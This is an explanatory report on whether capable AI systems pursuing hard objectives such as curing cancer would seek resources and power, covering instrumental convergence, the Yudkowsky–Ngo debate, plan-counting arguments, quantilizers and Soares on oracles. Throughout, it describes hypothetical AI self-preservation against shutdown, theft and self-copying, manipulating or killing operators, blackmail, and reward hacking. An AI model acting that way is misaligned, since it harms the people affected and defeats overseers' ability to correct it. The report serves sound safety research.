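# Whether AI systems that reliably achieve hard objectives must take unexpected routes, such as acquiring resources

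## The question and the terms it needs

AI safety researchers disagree about how a very capable AI system would pursue a hard objective, meaning an outcome that people can describe but do not yet know how to bring about. Some expect it to find strategies that nobody foresaw, including gathering resources and power. Others expect it to succeed mostly by using methods that people already have in mind, such as ordinary research, but faster and in greater quantity.

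Curing cancer is a common example. One AI might pursue this objective through a very large programme of ordinary research. It reads the literature, proposes drug targets, designs molecules, sends instructions to laboratories and learns from what fails, running thousands of experiments at once until the treatments work. Another AI with the same objective might put off the biology. It works out that it will need far more computers than it has, so it makes money on the financial markets and buys them. It expects regulators and hospital boards to slow it down, so it acquires influence over them. In a more harmful version, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, credit to earlier work by Soares, the AI kidnaps human test subjects, or covers the land with robotic laboratories at the expense of the biosphere.

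The question is whether an AI that could reliably cure cancer would have to start by acquiring money, computers and influence. Someone may doubt that it would have to and still think that it usually would, or that it might.

### Three claims

The answer "yes" rests on three claims that writers often run together:

1. A hard objective requires steering around obstacles.
2. Such steering leads to kinds of method that nobody foresaw.
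3. Those methods include taking resources or power at people's expense.

This report calls them the steering claim, the novelty claim and the taking claim. Researchers use "goal-directedness" for how well steering toward an outcome explains a system's behaviour, though they have competing definitions of it. The steering claim nearly restates what makes an objective hard. An AI trying to cure cancer will meet toxic drug candidates, resistant tumours and failed trials, and it will not succeed if it stops at the first of these. But it might get around each obstacle by running another experiment. Its route would be long and indirect, but an oncologist would recognise every step, so the steering claim would be true and the novelty claim false.

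An unexpected method need not involve taking resources or power. A physician of the 1830s who wanted to end cholera would have been thinking of medicines, but European cities ended it mostly with sewers and clean water. The physician did not have that kind of method in mind, and nobody considers it a seizure of power. To conclude that an AI system's unexpected methods would involve taking resources or power, one needs a further reason to think that doing so would work better than other unforeseen methods, including those that leave everyone better off.

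"Resources" here means anything with many uses, such as money, computing power, access, information or other people's labour. "Power" means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, including against opposition. An agent can acquire either without taking it from anyone. A cancer institute, for example, raises funds, buys equipment and hires staff as part of ordinary research. An early critic, Waser, built his case on this difference between acquiring and taking. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares, he argued in 2008 that cooperation and trade are themselves useful for nearly any goal, so intelligent systems would become ethical by necessity. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply with a formal model in which agents trade only as long as trade gains them more than force would.

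### Steps, routes and permission

In this report, a route is expected if it is a kind of method that the people who set the objective had in mind, such as experiments, proofs or engineering. Any other route is unexpected, whether it is harmless or harmful.

An expected route can contain very surprising steps. Suppose mathematicians ask an AI to prove a conjecture, and it does so by joining two fields that nobody had thought to join. The proof may astonish them, but the route is still expected, because they asked for a proof and can check this one like any other. The route itself would be unexpected if the AI had instead found the proof in the private correspondence of a colleague who had secretly solved the problem.

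That route would also be unauthorised, meaning that it lies outside what the system's operators permitted. A route can be unexpected without being unauthorised. Sewers, for example, were an unexpected answer to cholera, but nobody had forbidden them. If a company forbids its AI to look at the answers to a test and the AI looks anyway, the route is unauthorised, but the company foresaw it. Soares's kidnapped test subjects are a mixed case. Cancer researchers would expect a plan to include trials on human beings, but this plan is monstrous because the subjects have not consented, even if the science is not new.

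Whether something counts as a step or a route depends on the level of description. A chemist who designs drugs may see gene therapy as a different route, while a health minister would call both medical research. No definition removes this difficulty. A workable test is whether the people who set the objective would recognise the plan as the sort of thing they meant if they read a short summary of it beforehand.

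### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

Even if an AI's methods are unforeseeable, its results may be predictable. The standard argument for this uses chess and comes from *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A weak player watching Garry Kasparov play an ordinary grandmaster has to predict both players' moves the same way, by guessing whichever move looks best to him. But he can confidently predict that the game will end in a winning position for Kasparov, because he knows Kasparov is trying to win and believes he is strong enough to do it.

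Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, makes the point more precise using Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves, so a weaker player can only assign probabilities to them. Suppose you assign these probabilities, and another machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to them. Your forecast for any single turn is the same for both machines, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something good that you missed, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

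Arbital notes a limit to this reasoning. If a domain is simple and closed enough that people already know the best play, as in noughts and crosses, a stronger player cannot surprise them with a better one.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that control systems in general, not just intelligent ones, can have predictable outcomes and unpredictable actions. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will switch on, because that depends on the weather and how many people come in. This matters here because a thermostat has only one method, so people can be sure of an outcome without knowing the actions behind it even when the route is ordinary.

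Chess is more like the thermostat than it first appears. Deep Blue's surprises were all in its steps, because every move it made was a legal chess move. A program that can only choose among legal moves has no other route to winning. A system that can act on the world outside the board might win in other ways, for instance by altering the computer file that stores the position. Whether a system takes surprising routes, and not only surprising steps, therefore depends partly on what it can do.

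### Instrumental convergence

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, speculated about how a machine might gather resources to achieve its objective. In his example, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares retell it, a machine sets out to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The machine might decide to consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search through proofs more efficiently. The objective is harmless and mathematicians already use computers, so all of the harm would come from consuming the Earth to build the hardware.

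Steve Omohundro turned this sort of example into a general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk on the paper, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He took an intelligent system to be one that chooses the actions in the world most likely to accomplish its goal. The robot can't play chess once somebody switches it off, so it will act to prevent that. It can pursue almost any goal better with more space, time, matter and energy, so it will try to get them, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting anyone on the way. Omohundro said that unless its designers are very careful, the robot will steal and will break into other machines to copy itself.

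Nick Bostrom named the idea instrumental convergence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) argues that some things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology, and resources. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues for the sake of something else. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the overlap with three AIs. One wants digits of pi, another wants diamonds, and the third wants its reward button to stay pressed. All three could use factories, whether to build computers, to make diamonds, or to produce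 walls and weapons to put around the button.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He observed that most people have no urge to file a tax return, but many file one anyway to avoid trouble. Similarly, an AI could seek resources without having an urge to do so. It would only have to be a consequentialist, meaning that it chooses actions by the outcomes it predicts, and to predict that resources would help.

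A strategy can help an agent reach its goal and still be worse than the alternatives. In an example from Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, a $20,000 plane ticket would help you get to San Francisco, compared with doing nothing, but you would be foolish to buy it when somebody else sells one for $400. To show that agents with many different goals would converge on a strategy, one has to show that it beats the alternatives, which is easier for a broad class of strategies ("acquire resources") than for a narrow one ("mine them with pickaxes"). The same entry treats convergence as a default that holds for most goals and that designers could in principle build a system to avoid. Bostrom also qualifies the claim, noting that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for agents that lack the technology to do it efficiently or that have rivals of similar strength.

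Instrumental convergence is thus consistent with the lesson from chess. Nobody could list the AI's moves in advance, but one could name a broad class that would include many of them. Readers of Omohundro and Bostrom already expect an AI to gather resources. Doing so is still an unexpected route in the sense used here if the people who asked for a cancer cure had nothing of the kind in mind. It may not be unexpected at all if the amounts are modest and the means are lawful. For example, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a theorem-proving AI that spends money on research assistants and computing infrastructure, which any mathematics department with a large grant would also do.

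### Training, agents and reliability

In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, developers choose what to reward and leave the system to find out how to earn it, rather than programming the route line by line. The system attempts a task, receives a score and is adjusted slightly to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. This can go wrong in more than one way. Bales and colleagues recall a system that was meant to win a boat-racing video game but was rewarded for points. It steered in circles, collecting points indefinitely, and did not win the race. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system satisfies the measure without doing what the measure was meant to check. Another system learned to collect shields in a world with monsters and kept collecting them in a world without monsters, where shields were useless. Its reward had been sound, but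 what it learned did not suit the new surroundings.

A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text, and then usually train further, partly by reward, to follow instructions and solve problems. A language-model agent is such a model inside a program that lets it act. The model writes a command, and the program runs it on a computer or a website and returns the result to the model as more text. This repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. Auto-GPT, which gave ChatGPT access to the internet, was an early example. Unlike a chess program, an agent with a command line and a network connection can try much of what a person could try from the same keyboard, including things its operators never meant to allow.

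A system reliably achieves an objective if it succeeds across a wide range of circumstances. A system that reliably cures cancer, for example, would still have succeeded if the first drug had failed or the best laboratory had closed. In Yudkowsky's other example in *Belief in Intelligence*, a friend drives you to the airport through a city you do not know. You cannot predict the turns, but you can predict the arrival, and you would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town. One success does not establish reliability, since it could be due to luck or easy conditions. For small tasks, researchers can run an agent many times under varied conditions and count its successes. They cannot do this for a hard objective such as curing cancer, so calling a system reliable there is a judgement about what would have happened under other conditions. Reliability also comes in degrees,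 and a more reliable system must be able to overcome more kinds of obstacle.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Informal arguments, such as those Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo exchanged in their 2021 dialogues, can show which premises a conclusion needs and where two people disagree, but not how often something happens. Theorems about power-seeking rely on proof instead of intuition, and they hold for any system that meets their assumptions about agents, possible goals and the environment. Whether a trained language model meets those assumptions is an empirical question that the proof can't settle.

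In controlled tests, experimenters give real models a task, block the expected route or make it difficult, and record what the models do. By changing one condition and holding the rest fixed, they can find out what causes a behaviour as well as whether it occurs. But the situations are artificial, and the tasks are mostly short and often have solutions the experimenters already know, unlike hard objectives such as curing cancer.

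Incidents occur during other work, when an agent leaves its assigned route and someone notices. A single well-documented incident is enough to prove that such a departure can happen. It provides little evidence of how often departures happen, because few people report the times an agent did as it was told, and some departures may go unnoticed.

The hard objectives that AI has already reached bear most directly on the novelty claim, because we can ask what route each system took and whether the people involved had that kind of method in mind. But these are only the successes, achieved by the systems of the time with the tools their developers gave them. The objectives reached early may also be the ones that best suited familiar methods.

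## The argument from the space of possible plans

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Ngo debated how hard it would be to make powerful AI safe. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) moderated the debate on a chat server belonging to MIRI, which later published the logs. The debate kept returning to plans. Yudkowsky held that a plan good enough to achieve something very hard is dangerous whatever kind of system wrote it, unless someone has done difficult work to make it safe. Ngo thought this depended on the task, and hoped that some very valuable tasks would turn out to be safe.

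### What Yudkowsky and Ngo said about plans

Ngo began by separating understanding from action. He suggested that a system trained mainly to predict things will lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals. It might understand the world far better than any human and still be much less "agentic", by which he loosely meant having large-scale motives and pursuing them over long periods. He thought an AI that proves theorems, for example, could go well beyond human level without having any goal outside mathematics. He was also somewhat encouraged by GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could reason a fair amount without acting much like an agent.

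Yudkowsky answered that hard problems share a structure, whatever their subject. The solver searches through possible actions, works out what each would lead to, and picks one whose result scores well. He gave driving as an analogy. It would be very hard to build a system that drives red cars superbly but is nowhere near able to drive blue ones, because the two skills have nearly everything in common. He thought doing science and manipulating people also have much more in common than most people suppose, so training a system to do one is liable to make it able to do the other.

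Yudkowsky was less worried about mathematics. His picture of intelligence allowed that a program might prove a famous conjecture by memorising a vast number of shallow patterns and searching through them very deeply. Science seemed more worrying to him, because a scientist forms hypotheses about the real world and chooses experiments, and choosing an experiment is a kind of planning. An AI that only analysed data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would fall somewhere in between. But Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could do something drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a catastrophic one, which he called a pivotal act, and he could think of no pivotal act that consisted of proving theorems or analysing collider data.

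Ngo then asked about a system that writes plans for people to carry out. It would reason about consequences but would not choose its words to bring them about. Yudkowsky granted that such a system might be somewhat safer, but said it would be one line of code away from a dangerous system, since anyone could describe the real world to it and execute its output. To draw Ngo's attention away from the planner's psychology, Yudkowsky asked him to imagine a mindless time machine that emits whatever outputs will actually lead to the most paperclips. If killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, the machine's outputs will tend to kill them, even though the machine has no desires.

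Yudkowsky said the danger lies in how hard a system has to work to come up with its plan. He offered to write a harmless planner on the spot, a single command that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" That planner is both safe and useless because finding its plan took no work.

Ngo wondered whether training could produce a planner that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on influencing the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky thought that 1% would be plenty, because a system that designs microscopic machines and spends 1% of its thought on killing its operators will succeed.

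The alignment researcher Rohin Shah joined the discussion in November and made a point in favour of AI systems that only produce plans and leave people to carry them out. Such a plan can cause a catastrophe only if it is so complicated that the people following it do not notice where it leads. A system that only plans must therefore be more capable before things go wrong, though the danger remains. Yudkowsky's standard case was a plan for microscopic machinery, with megabytes of instructions for placing trillions of atoms, which no human could check. Both points seem right, but they apply to different plans. Shah's applies to plans that people can check, such as the protocol of a drug trial, which an ethics committee can read.

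Yudkowsky asked people who summarised the debate not to present any of this as his main argument, because he was answering Ngo's particular questions. He also repeatedly corrected people who summarised him as saying an AI would "need" to work in a particular way. He thought very little is strictly necessary across all the minds one could build, and that his claims were about what people would get by default from the methods they were likely to use first. So on his account, a system that achieves hard objectives does not have to be dangerous.

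### A list of every plan that would cure cancer

Many readers found Yudkowsky's point unclear. Raemon (2022), in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, tried to restate it as a partly fictional conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Raemon's character first guesses that the problem is inside the AI, which develops an inner process with its own aims even though its developers trained it carefully. Wentworth's character says that this misses something, and argues from the possible plans instead.

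1. Imagine a list of all the possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely each is to work. No AI has chosen anything yet.
2. The list is exponentially long, and most plans on it do not work.
3. Of the plans that might work, most involve choosing actions by their predicted outcomes and acquiring resources, because both help with nearly any goal.
4. Most ways of acquiring resources are unfriendly to people. A few bits of information are enough to specify the efficient pursuit of an outcome, but it takes a great many to specify what human beings value, and a plan that leaves those bits out will probably trample on something.
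5. The hard part of curing cancer is therefore to find a plan that works and is not hostile to people, and this is just as hard for a system that only proposes plans.

Raemon's character objects that a careful researcher could read the proposals and discard the unfriendly ones. He then answers that the researcher may be unable to tell which plans are unfriendly, and may have to read a huge number before reaching a good one. Wentworth's character adds that people tend to imagine asking for a hundred plans and finding about half reasonable, which he thinks badly underestimates the number of bad ones. Training the system to offer only reasonable-seeming plans might not help either, because some plans only seem reasonable.

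Soares liked the dialogue but added that a plan for a chaotic world is too big to write out beforehand, so it has to include a reasoner to work out the details along the way.

The third step is harmless by itself, since it also describes an ordinary cancer institute. Only the fourth step, a version of the taking claim, is alarming, and the reason for believing it is the remark about bits.

### Ngo's list of tasks

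In the most popular reply, Ngo proposed rereading the post with "cure cancer" replaced by other tasks, in roughly increasing order of ambition, to see where the argument stopped being convincing.

| Task put in place of "cure cancer" | Ngo's verdict on the argument |
|---|---|
| Beat a grandmaster at chess | Clearly fails |
| Write a poem as good as Shakespeare's | Very likely fails |
| Solve the Riemann hypothesis | Fails, he would guess |
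| Found a billion-dollar company | Open |
| Cure cancer | Open |
| Found a ten-trillion-dollar company | Open |
| Take over the USA | Open |
| Solve the alignment problem | Open |
| Take over the galaxy | Works, he grants for the sake of argument |

Chess programs beat grandmasters just by searching through chess moves, without acquiring resources. Yet long before Deep Blue, someone could have argued that the space of plans for beating a grandmaster is enormous, that most of the plans that work involve acquiring resources, and that most ways of acquiring resources are unfriendly. Every step would have been as plausible as it is for cancer.

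So the steps cannot be sufficient as they stand. Something about the task must matter too, and Ngo complained that the post did not say what it was or which side of the line curing cancer was on. Humans need a great deal of agency to attempt a cure, but they are bad at many kinds of abstract thought, which is why machines beat them so easily at chess. Machines less agentic than people could perhaps beat them at curing cancer too. Ngo admitted that he did not understand the intuitions behind Yudkowsky's own line, but he found it suspicious that most people fell short of it while Einstein was over it.

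The list shows that the argument needs another premise, though it does not refute the conclusion in the case of cancer. It also shifts some of the burden of proof to anyone who finds that conclusion obvious, since they should be able to explain why it is wrong for the Riemann hypothesis.

### The first AI that can do a task

A commenter called Ruby objected that even chess would be unsafe if the player were an arbitrarily powerful optimiser, which might drug its opponent to win. Omohundro had made a similar point about a chess-playing robot. Ngo replied that everyone agreed about arbitrarily powerful optimisers, and that he wanted to know how agentic the *first* AI able to do a given task would be.

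The two questions can have different answers because of how developers get an AI to do a task. They try one system after another, each somewhat more capable than the last, so the first to succeed will usually be only slightly more capable than the task requires. Deep Blue could beat Kasparov at chess and could do nothing else. A much more capable system might have won by threatening him, but that would tell us very little about what winning at chess requires. As Ngo put it, a highly intelligent and highly agentic AI will probably do undesirable things whatever task you give it, so its misbehaviour on one task is poor evidence about the task.

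Ngo hoped that the first AI to make great scientific discoveries would, compared with humans, be much better at science than at seizing power, though he did not expect it to be as narrow as a chess program. He drew an analogy with evolution. Humans took over the world before solving the Riemann hypothesis because evolution shaped their intelligence, general as it is, much more for building civilisations than for mathematics. Training a system on scientific problems might produce the opposite bias. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, because he thought that intelligence and agency are very strongly linked. Ngo was less sure, since evolution had pushed humans so hard toward agency that the way they combine the two might be peculiar to them.

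This framing eventually stops applying, as Ngo acknowledged, because at some point systems become so general that they could easily take over even if that is what they are worst at. Developers also do not stop at the first system that can do a task. If the first AI to cure a cancer is safe and its tenth successor is not, Ngo would be right that the task did not require a dangerous system, but people will still have to deal with the successor. His hope depended on the early systems being useful enough to help with that.

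Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argued in response to the chess example that a chess program stays within the game because its designers confine it to chess moves. A person told to win at chess, he wrote, would get a copy of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, rather than study openings. A person told to beat the best programs in existence would acquire resources. Mowshowitz expected a powerful general AI to reason the same way about chess, the poem and the Riemann hypothesis.

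He thought the question was whether the AI would find it easier to solve the problem directly, with known safe tactics and whatever it already has, or to seek power first. He conceded that an AI with enough resources and a path to the solution in sight would simply solve the problem, as a person would, but he thought this would seldom be the case for anything really worth doing. Ngo agreed with nearly all of this, but said it described what a highly capable agent would do with a task, while Ngo was asking about the least agentic system that could do it.

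Mowshowitz's concession is useful because it makes the answer depend on what people give the AI as well as on the objective. The answer could differ for two systems with the same objective if one has a large budget and a promising line of research and the other has only a single computer.

### Entanglement with the world

The commenter DaemonicSigil proposed the kind of premise that Ngo had found missing. Programs for any of the nine tasks would probably have to search through actions and evaluate their consequences, so search alone could not explain why some of them were dangerous. DaemonicSigil guessed that the danger depends mostly on how difficult a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Chess is isolated and, for a computer, easy. The Riemann hypothesis is difficult but isolated, so a safe system could probably solve it. Founding a billion-dollar company is difficult and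 thoroughly entangled.

The proposal sorts the clear cases well. Ngo asked why the line should fall at that level of difficulty rather than at half, twice or ten times that level. DaemonicSigil replied that nobody knew the threshold. The claim was only that, once a task is hard enough, any AI able to do it could also think of strategies that involve betraying its makers. A program might conceivably found a billion-dollar company just by trading shares very well. But if the company has to sell a real product in an established industry against strong competitors, the program has to outwit people, and a program that can outwit competitors is close to realising that it could outwit people in general. DaemonicSigil noted that a program could realise this and still be some way from being able to win.

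How entangled a task is depends partly on the system doing it. Garrett Baker, another commenter, pointed out that developers can build a chess program that models only the board, and can state its goal exactly in those terms. Stating the goal safely is much harder if they ask for plans to win at chess from a general system whose model of the world includes the opponent's body and job. Baker saw two ways to stay safe: limit the system's model to a domain small enough for people to specify fully what they want in it, or verify that the actions it recommends have no disastrous effects. He conceded that a specialised AI might cure cancer within such limits.

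The Shakespeare-level poem shows how a task can be entangled in a way that is easy to overlook. Although the writing itself involves only paper, only readers can judge whether the poem is as good as Shakespeare's. One commenter pointed out that manipulating people into raving about a poem might be easier than writing a great one, though the commenter did not expect this to happen. The same possibility exists for any task whose success is measured by human approval, but not for a proof that a computer can check.

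Some parts of cancer research are entangled with the rest of the world, and others are mostly isolated from it. Predicting how a molecule binds to a protein is nearly as isolated as chess. Recruiting patients, persuading regulators and paying for trials are not isolated at all, but people currently do this work. Whether the whole objective is entangled for the AI depends on how much of that work people hand over to it.

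### What a count of plans leaves out

An AI would not necessarily propose an unfriendly plan for curing cancer, even if most of the plans that would work are unfriendly. Almost none of the possible strings of a hundred letters and spaces are English, but a person or a language model asked for a sentence will nearly always produce English, because neither picks strings at random. Similarly, if an AI picked a plan at random, its chance of picking an unfriendly one would equal the proportion of plans that are unfriendly. To predict what an AI will propose when it doesn't pick at random, we need to know how its search weights the possible plans.

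The count also depends on how long plans are allowed to be. If each step offers ten options, there are 10 billion plans of ten steps and 100 billion of eleven, so eleven-step plans make up nine-tenths of all plans with eleven steps or fewer. A claim about "most plans" is therefore mainly about the longest plans counted, and adding pointless steps can lengthen nearly any plan. It is hard to see why an AI's behaviour should depend on such padded plans.

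Wentworth's character makes a better argument than a bare count of plans when he appeals to bits, because this weights the plans: every extra bit that a plan must get right halves the share of plans that get it right. If friendly ways of acquiring resources took thirty more bits to specify than the rest, only about one in a billion would be friendly. But the number of bits depends on what the system searching for plans has already learned. "Raise the money as a hospital would" is a very short description for a system that has learned from human writing what hospitals do, but an immensely long one for a system that starts from nothing. A language model has learned from human writing, so decent conduct takes few bits to specify. Fraud also takes few bits, since people have written a great deal about it. Which of the two the system tends to choose depends on its training and can't be determined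 by counting plans.

The number of unfriendly plans matters even less for a perfect maximiser, because it always takes the plan most likely to work. If that plan is friendly, the billions of unfriendly plans ranked below it make no difference. An argument for worrying about a maximiser therefore needs a different premise, that the plan *most* likely to work is unfriendly.

There is reason to suspect that the plan most likely to achieve a hard objective would often be an unexpected one. Martin Randall illustrated this in a reply to Ngo under *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*. In his example, an advisory AI looks for the plan most likely to win you a chess game against a grandmaster. It can suggest excellent moves, but you might misplay them or have a heart attack at the board. So it tells you to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. He infers that you know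 about his affair and will reveal it if he wins, so he loses on purpose, which covers the small risks that remain when you rely on good moves alone.

Ngo agreed that more agentic versions of a system would complete tasks better, but he denied that they are necessary for completing tasks very well. He therefore doubted that selecting for very good performance would produce them. Randall's example supports this, since the blackmail adds only the last few percentage points, and a system that stopped a little short of the best plan would not need it.

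### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, had already designed an agent that deliberately stops short of maximising its score, which she called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced the work. Taylor was addressing the problem that an agent which maximises a score may find solutions nobody intended if the score omits something people care about. Her example was an agent that maximises its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash.

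A quantilizer needs a source of plans that people trust, which for cancer might be the plans experienced oncologists would write. It ranks the plans by its estimate of how well each would achieve the objective, keeps the best fraction, q, and picks one of those at random, with probability proportional to how often the source would produce it. If the source produces a thousand plans with equal probability and q is 0.01, the quantilizer keeps the best ten and picks one of them.

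This limits the harm. In the example, each of the ten plans had 1 chance in 1,000 under the source and now has 1 chance in 10, which is a hundredfold increase, or 1/q. The same holds in general. Write p(x) for the probability that the source produces plan x, and h(x) for the harm the plan would do, which is zero or more. The kept plans had a total probability of q and must now have a total probability of 1, so each one's probability rises from p(x) to p(x)/q, while every discarded plan's falls to zero. It follows that:

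expected harm = (1/q) × [sum of p(x)h(x) over the kept plans] ≤ (1/q) × [sum of p(x)h(x) over all plans]

The last sum is the expected harm of taking a plan straight from the source, so a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of its source. It reaches this limit only if it keeps all the harmful plans. This approach has an advantage over reading the proposals one by one, because people don't have to recognise a harmful plan and only have to be right that the source seldom produces them.

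Lowering the fraction q, the share of top actions the designer keeps, makes the system more effective but also riskier, as *explained simply quantilizers* points out.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the oncologists' plans would cure the disease and 1 in 10 million is harmful. If each harmful plan counts as one unit of harm, expected harm equals the probability of picking one. If the ranking is accurate, a quantilizer with q of 0.001 keeps exactly the plans that work. Its chance of picking a harmful plan is at most 1,000 times 1 in 10 million, or 1 in 10,000.

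Now suppose that only 1 in a billion of the plans would work. To be confident of picking one, the quantilizer needs a q of one-billionth, and the bound becomes a billion times 1 in 10 million, which is 100. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound guarantees nothing, but it doesn't predict a disaster either. There are now a hundred harmful plans for every successful one, so it's possible that all the successful plans are harmful, or that none are. Settling which is true requires another argument, such as the one in Wentworth's fourth step.

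Keeping a larger share of the plans does not help. Suppose a cautious designer in the second case keeps the best 1 in 100,000. The chance of harm on each attempt is then at most 1 in 100, but the chance of success is only 1 in 10,000. Getting one cure would take about 10,000 attempts, and the expected number of harmful plans among them could again be as high as 100. The worst-case harm per success depends only on how common harmful plans are in the source compared with successful ones, whatever the value of q.

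The same is true without any selection. In the first case, people could carry out the oncologists' plans one after another. They would need about a thousand attempts to get a cure and would run a total risk of about 1 in 10,000, which is also the upper limit on the quantilizer's risk. The quantilizer's benefit is that it needs one attempt instead of about a thousand.

The quantilizer has to select among whole plans. If it instead keeps the best tenth of the options at each of ten successive decisions, a particular sequence of ten actions can become up to 10 billion times as likely as it was under the source, which makes any assurance about the source useless. The rate of harm also depends on what the source can propose. If it proposes only molecules for a laboratory robot to test on cells in a dish, perhaps 1 in a billion would make a good drug, as in the second case, but none of the proposals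 would involve hiring, deceiving or robbing anybody. Very hard selection is tolerable there for much the same reason as in chess.

Quantilizers also give a more precise version of the hope that AI will reach hard objectives by expected methods. If the trusted source consists of plans that the people who set the objective would have written themselves, the hope is that those plans succeed much more often than they cause harm. This does not capture the hope exactly, because a plan can be rare but still of a familiar kind, like a brilliant proof.

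### Missing plans and missing labour

Which of the two cases is more like curing cancer depends on why people have not yet cured it. Yudkowsky asked Ngo a similar question about a plan for saving the world: if humans could follow it, why was it so hard for them to think of? The question presupposes that people lack the idea, but sometimes they know what to do and lack the workers to do it. Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that vaccination protects against smallpox, yet the disease survived until the 1970s, when an international campaign ended it by tracing cases and vaccinating people. The campaign had better needles and hardier vaccine than Jenner did, but its basic method was still his.

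Other failures would remain even with more resources. Yudkowsky remarked that in the sixteenth century, a request for one mRNA vaccine would have been hardly easier to fulfill than a request for many. Thousands of extra physicians, using the plans physicians had then, would not have produced one in their lifetimes.

In his reply to Raemon's post, Soares called it plausible that a stupendous amount of fast trial and error would be enough to cure cancer, but he knew of no pivotal act that looked as easy. Cancer is also many diseases, and curing some of them may require a new idea, while curing others may only require someone to run the trials.

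Extra labour can make success common among the plans in a quantilizer's source, without any harder selection. For example, a plan to test 10 million compounds fails if a hundred technicians have to carry it out, but the same plan may succeed if an AI can do the work of a million technicians. If people lack an idea rather than labour, and almost none of their plans contains that idea, extra labour helps only if ordinary work can eventually produce it, as happened with the vaccine over four centuries.

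## The argument from unforeseen obstacles

Counting plans means treating each plan as a finished list of actions that an AI could hand over for people to carry out. Soares remarks that a plan for a chaotic world is too big to write out beforehand, which challenges this assumption.

### Why a plan has to contain a reasoner

A biologist who runs twenty experiments in a row, each with three possible results, has to choose each next step based on what she has just seen. A complete plan made in advance would need instructions for all 3^20 possible sequences of results, or about 3.5 billion. She will see only one of these sequences, so she has to think about only twenty results. Soares described a reasoner as a way of compressing a plan. "Do some science and digest the actual results" is a very short instruction, but it covers all 3.5 billion branches if someone who can think carries it out.

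Even with unlimited paper, someone writing the whole plan in advance would run out of time. A surprising result often forces a scientist to rethink the subject, and the planner would have to do that rethinking for every surprise that might occur, including those that never will.

Soares concluded that an AI built only to write plans, which researchers call an oracle, can respond to a very hard request in four ways. It can find no plan, run out of memory and time, produce a plan that tells people to run another reasoner, or ask for observations as they come in and recommend one action at a time. The first two are useless. In the third case people have to make sure the other reasoner is safe, and in the fourth the oracle is itself the reasoner, so Soares thought the word "oracle" would only make people feel safer than they were.

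Soares used chess as an illustration, because no program can list its moves for a whole game before the game starts. One reply to Raemon, *Looking at the A substitution, why doesn't this argument work?*, suggested that a chess oracle could do no better than name an opening move and tell you to look at the board and ask again. Other readers wondered whether a book of clever instructions could let a beginner beat a champion. But even if you can predict each of your opponent's replies with 98% confidence, a line of forty moves will go as predicted only 45% of the time. One reader checked a well-known opening against a database of games and found that the six expected replies came in a row only about 20% of the time. Soares granted that general principles might compress a chess plan somewhat without a full reasoner.

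The argument shows that somebody has to keep thinking while the project runs, but not that it has to be the AI. Grant proposals for medical research, for example, describe the first experiments in detail and leave the later ones to the scientists. An AI could recommend one experiment at a time to those scientists, who could refuse any of them. Soares expected each recommendation to be inscrutable by default, as a strong chess program's moves often are. A recommendation to test a compound on mice would be easier to judge, because the scientists would know what the experiment does even if they didn't know why the AI had picked that compound. This arrangement fails when decisions come too fast for people to follow, or when they can't understand even the recommended action.

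### Wanting in the behaviourist sense

By 2023 some people had noticed that language models such as GPT-4 showed little sign of wanting anything, and asked when the researchers who had predicted goal-driven machines would change their minds. Soares replied in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that the same models were also bad at long tasks, such as large, novel engineering projects. He claimed that these two observations were more or less the same fact.

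In Soares's usage, an AI wants an outcome *in the behaviourist sense* if it brings about that outcome from many different starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle, whether or not it has feelings. He borrowed an illustration from Yudkowsky. Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but if a blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, you might start to talk about its goals without knowing anything about how it works inside.

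Unexpected obstacles keep arising during long real-world tasks. A system that switches to a different goal after each obstacle will seldom achieve its original one. So a system that succeeds at such tasks has to keep returning to the same goal, which makes it look from the outside as if it wants to achieve that goal. This is a matter of degree, since a system can be goal-directed in some of what it does but not all.

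Soares called the connection almost tautological, and under his definition it nearly is, because anything that reliably completes long tasks in a surprising world counts as wanting to complete them. That makes the steering claim very hard to dispute, but it leaves open whether a system that wants things in this sense is dangerous.

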